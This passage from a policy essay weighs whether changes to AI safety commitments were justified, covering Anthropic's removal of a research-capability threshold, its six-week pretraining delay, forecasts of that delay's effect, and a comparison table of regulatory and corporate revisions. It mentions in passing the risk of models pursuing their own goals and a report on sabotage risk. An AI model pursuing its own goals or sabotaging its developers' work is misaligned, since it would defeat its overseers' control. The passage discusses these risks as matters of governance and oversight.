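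The timing of version 3.0 invites suspicion. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. But Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year. Anthropic had also just published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

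Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They reason that Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, used its escape clause and argued that the added risk was small, or dropped the promise openly. They prefer the last option because they think a company should be honest about its constraints instead of keeping a promise it would not follow. The change troubled them less than it did others, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still worry that dropping the promise makes the release of a dangerous model more likely. Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies, and some may use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken theirs.

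Some critics asked why Anthropic had not waited until the old rule forced a decision. Karnofsky answers that other companies would have learned from a last-minute change that they could scrap such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. That is a fair point, but because Anthropic changed the policy early, nobody can find out whether it would have kept its word.

### Anthropic's delayed model

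Anthropic still slowed down nine months after it dropped the implied promise to pause. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next model from November to January. He explains, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend) "than we had at that time".

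He announced other restrictions with it. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models' abilities to alignment and related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It will not use each new frontier model for research on making later ones more capable for 14 days after training it.

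No accident prompted the delay. By contrast, Altman said a security breach had forced OpenAI's pause earlier in the year, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei's evidence was more general. In September, he had named faster AI progress since the summer as one of two concerns that had changed his mind (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He had some support from people at competing companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development. They have a stake in the industry, but few of them had an obvious reason to help Anthropic.

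The company gives up time that could be valuable. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But better security also protects the company's most valuable property from theft, and a reputation for caution may reassure customers and regulators. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked in September whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

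Forecasters expect the delay to have little effect on how soon dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days, which Lifland and his colleagues think is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is on hold. The 14-day rule would have more effect if the company kept to it while AI takes over AI research. Lifland expects it to postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and that of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

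Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks he was too generous when he earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver ought to stop.

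Anthropic delays its next model by at least 42 days, and the rest of the world gains two or three days. These forecasts measure only time, so the delay could be worth more than they suggest if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models much harder to steal.

The delay is some evidence that successors can tighten a safeguard without being compelled to. It is also the easiest revision to reverse, because Amodei can restart pretraining whenever he likes. In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. He may still be right, since the policy did not require this delay and the forecasters do not consider its effect significant.

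### Where the checks give no verdict

| Revision | New evidence cited | Support from people without a stake | Gain to the revisers or their allies | Can successors undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes, about the technology | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Proposed delay of EU high-risk duties | Yes, about readiness | Weak, with many groups opposed | Companies save costs | Yes, but not harm done meanwhile |
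| Revocation of Biden's order | None | Voters, in part | Developers avoid reporting | Yes, but not the missing reports |
| American framework of June 2026 | Details withheld | Unclear | Officials gain power | Yes |
| End of OpenAI's profit cap | Yes, about competition and costs | Partial | Very large | Hardly |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | Yes, about tests and politics | Mixed | Freedom to keep training | The text, but not a released model |
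| Anthropic's delay | General, with no incident | Some | Reputation and security, at a cost in time | At any time |

The European rules for general-purpose models look like learning on every check. The removal of OpenAI's cap does worst, because the gain was very large, the stated reason was weak and the change is nearly permanent. The people who removed it may still have been right that the company could not raise enough money with the cap in place.

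When people loosen a rule that restrains them, their gain is poor evidence of whether the change was justified. Anthropic would have benefited from dropping its implied promise to pause whether or not the promise had become foolish, so the benefit is not evidence either way. A change that goes against the revisers' own interests is more informative, but a company can also profit from looking careful.

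The evidence check has a different weakness, because it does not specify what the evidence must be about. The revisers did not show in any of the four cases of loosening that AI had become less dangerous than the founders believed. They argued that the rule was hard to follow, expensive or out of step with competitors. Such arguments can be sound, since a safeguard gives no protection if nobody can carry it out. But companies could make the same arguments against a safeguard that was working as its founders intended, because effective safeguards are often expensive.

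Knowing when a revision was first planned could settle some of the doubtful cases. If Anthropic's drafts show that it planned to drop the AI R&D-4 threshold in early 2025, when its models were clearly below it, the change was probably not meant to avoid an awkward result. If the idea first appeared in January 2026, it becomes more likely that the company's commercial interests drove the decision. Amodei says the company now works with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and they could ask to see the drafts.
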